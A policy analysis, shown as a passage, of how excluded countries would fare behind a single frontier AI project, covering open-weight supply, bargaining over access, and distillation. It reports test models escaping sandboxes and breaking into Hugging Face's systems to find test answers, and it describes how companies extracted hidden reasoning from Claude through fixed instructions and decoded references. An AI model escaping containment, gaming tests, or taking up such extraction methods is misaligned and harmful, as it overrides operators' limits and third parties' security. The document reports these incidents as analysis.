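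## Would a lag of a few months make exclusion tolerable?

A steady lag of four months would do little harm to most of an excluded country's economy, but it could leave the country badly exposed to cyberattacks and military pressure. The damage would depend mainly on how fast AI was improving and on whether the country had enemies or close competitors inside the single project.

Suppose that the lag stays at about four months, close to Epoch AI's average for early 2026, and that the country has the chips and engineers to run the best open-weight models.

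### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change economies slowly however fast it improves. If they are right, a four-month lag matters little. In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI brings benefits when people deploy it, not when laboratories develop it. Deployment is slow because companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In the slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades.

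A hospital that needs five years to reorganise its work around AI loses very little by starting with a model four months older than the best one. It can also switch to a better model during those years.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, reach a similar conclusion for middle powers, meaning fairly rich or influential countries other than the United States and China. Their example is a tax authority that wants AI to flag suspected fraud. Existing models can already compare declarations and spot anomalies. The work is slow because officials have to justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a newer model would barely speed that up. They also point out that the United States spent $27 billion from 2009 on digitising hospital records, yet more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day filling them in.

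Tasks like these have threshold value, meaning that once a model is good enough, a better one adds little. For such a task, the country waits four months once, and then its own model does the job as well as the project's. ORF Middle East, a think tank, judges that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work.

Software is the main counterexample. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annual revenue in the 15 months after it released its coding agent, Claude Code, to everyone in May 2025. Many of Anthropic's customers could have used something cheaper. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open-weight models 70–90% cheaper than equally capable closed ones. The customers evidently thought that the newest model, or the software around it, was worth the higher price. Coding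 agents probably spread fast because programmers can test the results immediately and don't have to wait for laws to change.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. AI already does some of this work. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that coding agents already make up much of the talent at frontier developers. Hospitals and tax offices might still adopt AI slowly under recursive self-improvement, but the project could use its best models for its own research without waiting for them.

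### What the project could charge for access

A simple calculation gives the limit that a fallback puts on the project's price. Suppose that full access to the project's models would be worth 100 to the country, in some unit that covers money, health and security together, and that running open-weight models would be worth 70. Both numbers are invented. The most the country would pay is

V(project) − V(fallback) = 100 − 70 = 30.

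The country would do better to refuse any higher price and use the open-weight models. If the fallback were worth only 20, the country would pay up to 80 for the same access.

The price could fall anywhere between zero and that maximum. Economists often predict it with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If the country pays p, it gains 30 − p. The project gains p, assuming it can serve one more country at no cost and loses nothing if the talks fail. The product p × (30 − p) is largest when p is 15, so the two sides split the 30 equally.

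| | Good fallback | Poor fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the project's models to the country | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the fallback | 70 | 20 |
| Most the country would pay | 30 | 80 |
| Payment under an equal split | 15 | 40 |
| What the country keeps under an equal split | 85 | 60 |
| What the country keeps if the project dictates the price | 70 | 20 |

If the project can dictate the price, the country ends up with exactly what its fallback is worth, so it gets the full value of any improvement in the fallback. It would get only half that value if the two sides split the gains from a deal equally. A good fallback is therefore most valuable to countries with little other bargaining power.

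Today's market gives some support to this reasoning. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that open-weight models limit what frontier developers can charge, because customers can switch with a small change to their software. But the limit can be high. In their example, the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25, almost 22 times as much. The fallback limits only the premium customers will pay for the better model, and for some work they will pay a large one.

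Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage*, a blog post by a former member of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, applies the same reasoning to governments. It argues that middle powers should fund their own open models, partly because a better alternative would give them more leverage in negotiating for American ones. Governments already grant access to models as a favour. The post cites reports that the US Treasury Secretary, on a trip to Japan, told the government that selected Japanese banks would get access to Anthropic's Mythos.

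The calculation leaves out several things that could change the price a lot. One is that the project's members could make refusal more painful by threatening the country in an unrelated area. According to Leicht, American negotiators brought food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain in December 2025. If refusing also meant tariffs or lost intelligence that left the country 25 worse off, having no deal would be worth 45 instead of 70, and the country would pay up to 55.

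A country might also have something the project needs, such as chipmaking machines. If the project would lose 10 from a failed negotiation, the equal-split payment would fall from 15 to 10. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, wants middle powers to pool such assets and trade them for access. *Features and Targets* doubts that this would work, because a country has leverage only if it can withstand American retaliation. Excluded countries would also have few of these assets to pool, since the Intelsat plan would make the main chipmaking countries founding members.

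Finally, the project might not sell its best models at all. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects new models to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted American firms, and to everyone else only a few months after development, often with limits on use. If ordinary customers had to wait four months, the project would be selling them models not much better than the open-weight ones available by then. It could charge the country no more than 10 for a delayed and restricted service worth 80.

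### How much capability fits into four months

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can handle, are a convenient way to convert months into capability because they have grown by repeated doubling. The ratio between the closed model's time horizon and the open-weight model's is

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

Mozilla's ratio of 1.74 came from a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months. The table keeps the same lag but varies the doubling time. Its last column assumes that the project's best model can handle tasks that take a skilled person a 40-hour week.

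| Doubling time | Ratio for a 4.4-month lag | Longest task for the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months (Mozilla's estimate) | 1.74 | 23 hours |
| 4 months (scaling01's estimate) | 2.1 | 19 hours |
| 2 months | 4.6 | 9 hours |
| 1 month | 21 | 2 hours |

At the current pace, the excluded country's model can do about half a week's work on its own. Its staff would have to split a longer job into two or three parts and check the results in between, which is inconvenient but manageable. If horizons doubled every month, they would have to split the same job into about twenty parts, and the project could run its research with far less human help than the country could. Horizons would double every one or two months only if AI greatly sped up AI research, which could also lengthen the lag.

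These figures describe ability and don't directly measure economic value. They also don't measure the delay, which is the same at every pace of progress. The country's model can do whatever the project's model could do 4.4 months earlier.

Some value grows with capability instead of stopping at a threshold. For this value, the simplest assumption is that the excluded economy is identical to the project's but always four months behind. If both grow by 3% a year, the excluded country is about 1% poorer than it would be without the lag. At 30% a year it is 8% poorer. If output doubles every year it is 21% poorer, but still rapidly getting richer.

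Leicht expects the damage to be worse than this because he thinks a lead compounds. In his account, firms with the best AI build a better product, test it, feed the results back into the AI and improve the product again, while their competitors stay a few months behind. But a constant lag does not compound by itself. If both economies grow at the same steady rate, the follower is poorer by the same percentage every year. That percentage grows only if growth keeps accelerating, if the lag lengthens, or if the leader can turn a temporary lead into a permanent one.

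Leicht's example of a permanent lead is patents. A firm in a member country that discovers a new material four months early could patent it, and an excluded country's firms would then have to pay for it or do without for up to twenty years. The excluded country could refuse to enforce the patent at home, but its exporters would still be bound by it abroad. Leicht also says a few months' lead in research might matter little in the near term, because a new product can take 24 months to reach production. He worries about a later period, when automated factories would shorten that delay.

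### Contests

In some activities, a model's usefulness depends on how good it is compared with a rival's. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* lists cyberattack and defence, financial trading and the large-scale provision of services. No fixed level of capability is enough for these, because the standard rises whenever a rival gets a better model. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* points out that high-frequency trading firms already spend huge sums to act microseconds before their competitors.

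Suppose each side's chance of winning a contest is proportional to the length of task its model can handle. With a 4.4-month lag and task lengths that double every 5.5 months, an excluded country would win 36% of its contests against an otherwise equal opponent inside the project. It would win 18% if task lengths doubled every two months, and 5% if they doubled every month. The rule is invented, and real contests also depend on money, soldiers and geography. But it shows how a lag that barely affects a hospital could be decisive for an army if AI progress sped up, even if the lag stayed at 4.4 months.

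A country could make up for some of the lag by using more computing power to give its models extra attempts at a task, which raised success rates considerably in Lyptus Research's hacking tests. That would work against a small or poor opponent, but the project would probably have far more chips than any excluded country and could use the same method on a larger scale.

Leicht also expects contests to spread into ordinary government, where companies and citizens with better AI could produce legal challenges, regulatory filings and complaints faster than a ministry with weaker AI could process them. This seems a smaller problem for an excluded country, since most people filing these there would use the same open-weight models as the ministry. Foreign companies with access to the project's models would be the exception.

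Relative weakness would matter even to a country that was getting richer. Leicht grants that life outside the frontier might be comfortable by today's standards, with steady growth and better health care. But he worries that the leading country would become so much stronger that it could demand military bases, land or natural resources, and the weaker one could not refuse. In the bargaining calculation, the project could lower the value of having no deal by threatening force, so a country with excellent open-weight models for its hospitals could still face very harsh terms.

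The strength of this argument depends on how much of life is competitive. Security clearly is, and so are some markets in which the best product takes most of the sales, but schools, hospitals and most public services are not. Leicht's broader claim that thin margins will decide the fate of whole national industries is a forecast, and his current examples, trading and AI development, are unusually competitive.

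### The defenders' window

In cybersecurity, AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the newest closed models. When a new closed model can find flaws that earlier models missed, these defenders can use it to find and fix them in their own systems. A few months later, an open-weight model with similar abilities comes out, and anyone can use it to attack, without the safeguards that closed developers can enforce.

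An excluded country would get none of this time. It would receive the new capability when the weights came out, on the same day as criminals. If the lag were four months, a bank in a member country could spend that time finding and fixing its flaws, while a bank in the excluded country would start looking when the attackers did. The lag in cyber capabilities is probably longer, since Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026, and the excluded country's disadvantage would last longer too.

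Defenders in member countries would protect the excluded country to some extent. When they find a flaw in a browser or operating system used worldwide, its maker normally publishes a fix. But attackers can use a fix to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits demonstrated. Nobody inside the project would check software that only the excluded country uses, such as its tax system or the programs that control its dams. The country's own staff would have to do that with weaker models.

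Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that cyber defence will take years to catch up with the threat. If so, a four-month head start would protect only the most urgent systems, and member countries would be vulnerable as well. The head start would still matter, most of all in the weeks after a strong open-weight model came out, when many attackers would first try it.

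Criminals who rely on open-weight models would have no better tools than the excluded country's defenders, but members' intelligence services and anyone who had stolen the project's weights would have better ones. Leicht mentions early media reports that the US National Security Agency may have used Mythos for offensive operations while adversaries had no access to it. He also points out that an agency with a private stock of unpublished flaws would want to know, before the rest of the world repaired them, which ones a new model could find. Members might therefore use part of the window to attack excluded countries instead of protecting everyone.

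Europe was briefly excluded from a frontier model in June 2026. On 2 June Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5 so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) reports that the US Department of Commerce ordered the company on 12 June to cut off every foreign national, and lifted the order on 1 July. The best open-weight model that Europe could download during those 19 days was GLM-5.2. It was not close to a substitute, at least for cyber defence, because in CAISI's tests on ExploitBench it scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview, an earlier model than the one Europe had lost.

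### Risks that a fallback cannot reduce

Open-weight models would not protect a country from accidents inside the project. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed its past tests and found three cases in which its models had got out of supposedly sealed environments and entered other organisations' systems. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who describe these incidents, conclude that safety requires a say in how developers train and oversee models and how fast they proceed. A country does not get that say from access alone or from downloading a model.

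The bargaining calculation shows why a good fallback doesn't help here. Suppose that the project's work exposes every country to an expected loss of 40, whether or not it signs. Access to the project's models is then worth 60 instead of 100, and the fallback is worth 30 instead of 70. The difference is still 30, so the country would pay as much for access as before, and its threat to walk away would be just as strong.

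A country could still use whatever bargaining power it had to ask for inspections or safety tests instead of a lower price. But every other country would share the benefit, so each would have a reason to save its bargaining power for something only it would receive. Excluded countries would do better to negotiate together, but under the Intelsat plan most of them would have no seat on the board where they could do so.

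A short lag might even increase the danger, because it would weaken the main safety argument for a single project, which is that it would be free to slow down. If open-weight models were four months behind, the project could pause for only about four months before others caught up, so the fallback that excluded countries relied on would put pressure on the project to hurry. However, a short lag would also limit how far the project could abuse its lead, so the countries most worried about domination might accept the extra risk.

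Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized economies form a partnership to train frontier models in data centres spread across several countries. Members would then have a say over at least one developer, but they would not control what the original project did. Europe also has only about a tenth of America's operational computing power for AI, and both the Intelsat and MAGIC plans would try to stop anyone else from training at the frontier.

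### Which countries could live with the lag

| Kind of value | Examples | Cost of a steady four-month lag | Countries with most to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Transcribing medical notes, flagging suspect tax returns | Each new use starts four months late | Almost none, if they can run the models |
| Proportional | Software, research, general business output | 1% of output at 3% growth, a fifth if output doubles every year | Countries with large software and research industries |
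| Contest | Cyber conflict, war, financial trading | From a slight disadvantage to defeat, depending on the pace of progress | Countries with enemies or close competitors inside the project |

A four-month lag would be a minor problem for a poor, mainly agricultural country with no hostile neighbours. Its clinics, schools and tax office would gain far more from today's open-weight models than they would lose by not having the newest models. Its main difficulty would be getting the chips and staff to run any strong model, and exclusion would make that worse only if the project also restricted chip sales.

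An industrial exporter outside the project would have more to lose. Its car makers or chemical companies would compete with firms that used better AI for design and software, and profit margins in these industries are often thin. They would be safest where production depends on factories, skilled workers and private data, which a better model can't quickly replace. Leicht thinks a factory able to work closely with an AI model might be almost as hard to build as the model itself. Banks, software companies and online services would have less of this protection because their customers can switch suppliers quickly.

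A country in a territorial dispute with a member of the project would probably find even a four-month lag intolerable. Its opponent would always have the newer model, could choose when to act, and would know roughly how long that advantage would last. The lag could be harmless for years and then matter a great deal in a single crisis. The country might seek protection from an ally inside the project, but Chatham House warns that alignment with a superpower doesn't guarantee access to the newest models in a crisis.

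### What middle powers should do about it

Garicano and Saa-Requejo want a coalition of middle powers to fund a shared open-weight model one or two tiers behind the frontier. In normal times it would keep prices down, and if the leading developers rationed access, the members could fall back on it. They think it would probably be affordable because it would not have to beat the best models. Private investors put $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, yet Chinese companies published most of the strong open-weight models. The Chinese figure leaves out public money, so building models slightly behind the frontier costs more than the comparison suggests, but still much less than building the leading ones.

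Leicht does not think a model of this kind would solve the problem. He told 80,000 Hours that if a four-month gap is dangerous, a country that is reliably four months behind is still in danger, and only a frontier model of its own would help. He estimated that building one would cost about $500 billion over four years, with around 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, and that every six months of delay would add at least $100 billion. He did not expect governments to pay. A single project would make this even harder, since its members could refuse to sell the chips.

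His preferred plan is to quickly provide American companies with sites and power for data centres in return for guaranteed access to their models. The companies would then have a financial reason to lobby Washington against cutting off their host countries. This might work in today's market, but it would work much less well with a single project under direct government control, because no independent company would be left to lobby.

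Leicht's objection to a follower model is too sweeping, because the effect of a lag depends on the use. A four-month lag could be dangerous for a country's cyber command and trivial for its tax office. Even where the lag does matter, a country whose fallback is worth 70 is in a much stronger position than one whose fallback is worth 20. Leicht accepts part of this in *Import Imperatives*, where he recommends that allies keep a developer such as France's Mistral within reach in case suppliers cut them off. But he warns that governments tend to protect such developers by pushing officials and firms to use their products. A country that forced its exporters to use a weak national model could do itself more harm than the lag would.

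*Features and Targets* avoids this mistake by separating the two needs. Governments would keep trying to buy frontier access for fields where relative capability matters, and would hold an open model in reserve in case they lost that access. An excluded country would at first have only the open model, so its priority would be to use it well. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The Tony Blair Institute adds that national models built from scratch quickly become obsolete, while much of the gain goes to countries that build applications. A country that followed this advice would spend its money on software, training and testing instead of its own model, and would depend on someone else to keep publishing good weights.

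## Who would still publish open weights if a single project existed?

A country can rely on open-weight models only while some developer close to the frontier is willing to publish its weights and that developer's government allows it. In 2026 most of these developers were Chinese companies, and officials in both Washington and Beijing were discussing ways to restrict them. A single AGI project would change who wanted to publish and who was allowed to, and the effect would depend mainly on whether China belonged to the project.

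### Today's suppliers

The supply of open-weight models has shifted from Western to Chinese companies since 2023. Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, lists the key releases. Meta and the French company Mistral made six of the eight from 2023 and 2024. Chinese companies made nine of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss. Chinese models also lead in usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models there were open-weight in August 2026, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

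Z.ai's reasons for publishing are the best documented. Its flagship model was closed in 2024, but DeepSeek-R1's success changed its managers' minds, its product director said in an interview cited in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). He said that publishing could make the company famous, and that it could then earn money from paid access and partnerships. He also thought publishing was Z.ai's only way into the American market, because customers there would not accept a service run by a Chinese company. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this strategy to Huawei's expansion in telecoms, in which the company gives away one part and makes other countries dependent on the rest.

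Chinese developers also publish because they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power. In 2025 America's four biggest technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, while their Chinese equivalents invested less than $40 billion. When a company publishes its weights, developers around the world improve the model for free, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it.

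The Chinese government has its own reasons to encourage open-weight releases. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged countries to seize the opportunity of open-source AI, and the Atlantic Council says this made China's lead in open models explicit state policy. Cheung and Wang quote a Chinese law professor who expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can also run open-weight models offline on classified data, with no provider that could cut them off.

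A few Western companies still publish the weights of strong models. Amazon released Ergo in December 2026, Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models with much of their training data, and Mistral and the American start-up Thinking Machines also release weights. Amazon rents out servers and Nvidia sells chips, so both probably earn more when customers run models themselves. OpenAI has no such business, and its open-weight gpt-oss was much weaker than the models it sells.

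### Moves towards closed release

No company is committed to publishing open weights forever. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that economics alone determines the supply of open models, and that it is still unclear which business strategies can support them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says that Chinese state support has played a substantial part and might not continue.

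Some developers have already pulled back from publishing open weights. Meta made four of the eight releases in Lambert's list for 2023 and 2024, but offered its 2026 model Muse Spark only as a service. Lambert still lists Muse with Llama among Meta's open-weight families, so Meta has not given up open release. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only as a service. According to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite, Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything, while its managers cared more about revenue from paid access. Qwen's popularity did not settle the argument in favour of publishing, although developers had by then built more than 100,000 models from it.

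Companies that do publish weights now often sell access to the model first. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before it released the weights, and to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days. Z.ai also sold access to GLM-5.3 first, starting on 14 August 2026, but it said it was holding back the weights to allow two weeks for safety evaluations with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

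The delay made little difference to users. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the weights to 25 August, so the wait was no longer than Moonshot's. Z.ai also presented the release as a help to defenders, announcing that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws and offering to scan open-source projects for more, according to Axios. The reason for the delay matters more than its length. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Two months later, Z.ai accepted that a model's hacking ability could be a reason to hold back its weights. By that reasoning, a stronger model could justify a longer delay, or no release at all.

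### The American debate in summer 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 intensified the American argument over open weights. In late July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly training on the outputs of American models. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes these threats and cites a source close to the administration who said that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies lobby the administration to ban open-weight models.

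Critics have opposed open weights on both economic and safety grounds. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argued that open-weight models discourage investment in the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this, arguing that he misunderstands how markets create value. Ball's argument would be weaker if governments paid for frontier training. But a single project would still have a similar complaint, because free models nearly as good as its own would limit what it could charge.

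The safety argument would probably be more influential in a single project, since safety is the main reason for creating one. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities, because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

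Defenders have benefited from the same lack of refusals. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the request because it contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. An excluded country would need such a model even more, since it could not ask the project to relax its safeguards.

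The US administration did not ban open-weight models in the summer of 2026. Anthropic and Nvidia opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). On 4 August the White House told companies that its voluntary testing of frontier models before release would not cover American open-weight models, though officials might review them later if their capabilities jumped, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models", 2026). Mozilla wrote in September that the US government had debated a ban and decided against it.

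The administration had no obvious legal means of stopping the spread of Chinese weights, even if it had wanted to. Cheung and Wang note that the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled only the weights of closed models. Washington could hinder the companies, for example by cutting off their supplies or their American customers, but that would not remove copies from other countries' servers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints.

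### Beijing's discussions

Chinese officials were considering limits at the same time. Potkin (2026), in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Her sources did not know whether the limits would take effect, and said they might apply only to future models. The sources also said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China.

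The most likely form of control is a tiered system. At a meeting held by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, the law scholar Chen Bing proposed requiring only registration for basic open models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would not normally be allowed to publish models that bear directly on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the release of any model whose weights could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems. That rule would probably have blocked the release of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained to find them.

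None of this had become law by mid-August, according to Cheung and Wang. Uren predicted in July that the supply of highly capable open-weight models would soon dry up. Since then Z.ai has published GLM-5.3, Moonshot has published K3.1 Pro, and Amazon has published Ergo. His prediction has been wrong so far, but the governments have more reason to impose limits as the models improve.

### How membership would change the supply

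Governments that belonged to a single project could forbid their own companies to publish. The table shows which of today's suppliers that would affect.

| Developers | American or Western project | Project shared by the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Free to publish if Beijing allows it | Bound by the project's rules |
| Amazon, OpenAI, Nvidia, Thinking Machines | Bound by the project's rules | Bound by the project's rules |
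| Mistral | Depends on whether France joins | Depends on whether France joins |

If the single project were Western, Chinese companies might well keep publishing open weights. Their shortage of computing power would be worse, so they would have more use for outside help. Beijing could also gain influence by supplying countries left out of the project. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing does little harm to China's security, because the only rival with enough chips to threaten China with these models is the United States, which already has better ones. This argument would be even stronger if the United States led the single project.

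Other motives would weaken. Z.ai publishes partly to reach American customers, but under Forethought's Intelsat plan, members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that refused its terms. Beijing would also have more reason to treat its best models as military secrets. If officials already feared what Washington might do with Mythos, they would be more afraid of a project that included every leading American company.

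Most plausibly, Chinese companies would publish models somewhat weaker than their best. An excluded country's lag would then be China's own lag plus the time Beijing held models back. For example, if China were four months behind the project and held each model back for six months, the excluded country would be ten months behind.

If the United States and China shared the project, almost every current supplier of open weights would be based in a member state. MAGIC aims for this membership, and its moratorium would stop companies in member states from training strong new models, whether or not they wanted to publish them. The remaining suppliers would be companies in countries that stayed out, and members would deny those countries chips.

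Removing Chinese models from today's market gives a rough estimate of the first loss. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the closed frontier and the best American one 177 days behind, so losing Chinese releases would have added almost three months to the lag. This comparison favors the American side, because Ergo, the American model, was two days old and K3.1 Pro had been out for a month. On the day each model's weights came out, the lag was 64 days for K3.1 Pro and 175 days for Ergo.

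The true loss could be larger, because developers in other countries build on Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on Qwen. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, says that Western start-ups use Chinese models as a starting point for their own, as teachers and as a source of training data. The 177-day figure is also not a forecast for a single project, because Amazon would be part of either a Western or a joint one. Raschka does not rank open-weight models from the rest of the world, so his figures cannot be used to estimate the lag in a market with neither Chinese nor American releases.

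If the founding agreement ended frontier training or open release everywhere, the lag would grow by a day every day. If K3.1 Pro were the last strong open-weight model, the lag would reach 458 days, or 15 months, by December 2027. If the length of task that closed models can handle kept doubling every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, the best closed model could then do tasks nearly seven times as long as K3.1 Pro could.

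The project could also publish weights itself. OpenAI did something similar when it released gpt-oss, a model well below its best. A project might release older models to win goodwill or to persuade other countries not to train their own. The project's members would then choose the lag, and they could lengthen it to punish countries outside the project. Under the Intelsat plan, the United States would have enough votes to block a release.

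### Would excluded countries publish their own models?

A single project would give the countries outside it a much stronger reason to build models together. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a possible "third stack", based on open-source models and varied hardware, for middle powers that want to depend on neither the United States nor China. It would work only if they agreed on common standards and pooled their purchasing power. Companies left out of the project would also have idle engineers, some of whom might move to a country that welcomed them.

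Lack of means is a bigger obstacle than lack of motive. The new European laboratory has far less money than a frontier model costs. Two of its seven founding countries, Germany and the Netherlands, are also on Forethought's list of likely founders for the Intelsat project, whose members would ban frontier training elsewhere, so they would have to choose between the two. A group that waited until a single project existed would also be trying to buy chips from that project's members.

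Even a successful group might not publish its weights, because countries that had paid nothing would then get the same model as those that had paid for it, and so would criminals. The members might prefer to share the weights only among themselves, which would not help anyone else. China's example suggests that a state may still pay for open models if it wants influence abroad. An excluded country that could not join a group would have to hope that one of the groups wanted good relations with it.

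### How fast downloaded weights age

Excluded countries would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the frontier each month. Sequoia Capital makes the same point about a scenario in which China stops publishing open weights.

Further training could slow this decline. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. In about three months, Moonshot raised the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index from 44 to 55, closing 11 of the 14 points between K3 and the best closed model, which then scored 58.

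The improvement was mostly in tasks with many steps. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks on a computer's command line, the score rose from 13% to 67%. Scores rose only from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and from 23% to 25% on a physics test. Further training seems to make a model much better at using what it already knows, but to improve its knowledge and scientific reasoning much less.

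An excluded country with good engineers could therefore keep an old model useful for office and programming work for some time after the supply of new weights stopped. It would have less success with scientific research, and it would lack Moonshot's training data and experience. A limit on the size of training runs might permit updating the old model if this used little enough computation, but a project that wanted to keep other countries behind could lower the limit.

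## What would secrecy do to the lag?

A secretive single project would probably lengthen the lag and make it much harder to measure. Open-weight developers do a lot of their own research, but they also learn from the leaders by training on their models' outputs, reading their papers, hiring their staff and sometimes stealing from them. They also learn that something is possible when a leader announces it. A project could close some of these channels more easily than others.

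### Distillation

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs on a large number of tasks. The most valuable outputs are reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before answering. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested the value of traces on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model that solved under 1% of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3%, while training on the traces of Gemini, Claude or GPT models raised it to 52–55%. On a harder set, traces helped much less, giving 12–16% compared with 11% for answers alone.

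Closed developers therefore hide the full traces and show users a summary, although the small model learned something even from summaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Chinese companies got around this. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning in its answer by adding a fixed instruction to every request. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, then prompted Claude in a new session to turn it back into text.

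Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so these companies reached it through resellers with thousands of fake accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by February. In September Anthropic accused seven companies and gave these figures for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
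|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

In July, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. In September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of their development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

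None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* ("White House official accuses Kimi of copying Anthropic, Kimi employee hits back") reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, had mocked the July accusation. He said Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to do all its research, distillation and training in 15 days. His dates are misleading, because Fable 5 first came out on 9 June, and 1 July was the day the American government lifted its order cutting off foreign users. But even the five weeks from 9 June to K3's release would have been enough only for the last stage of K3's training. Xia did not address Anthropic's Opus models, which Anthropic later said Moonshot had used on a large scale.

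*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. The ministry is right about the technique, but this does not answer the charge of fake accounts. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figures, which come from its own records, and Anthropic has an interest in tighter controls on its Chinese competitors. Still, the detail in the September report makes it hard to doubt that the campaigns happened, though it is less certain how much they helped.

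### How many months distillation saves

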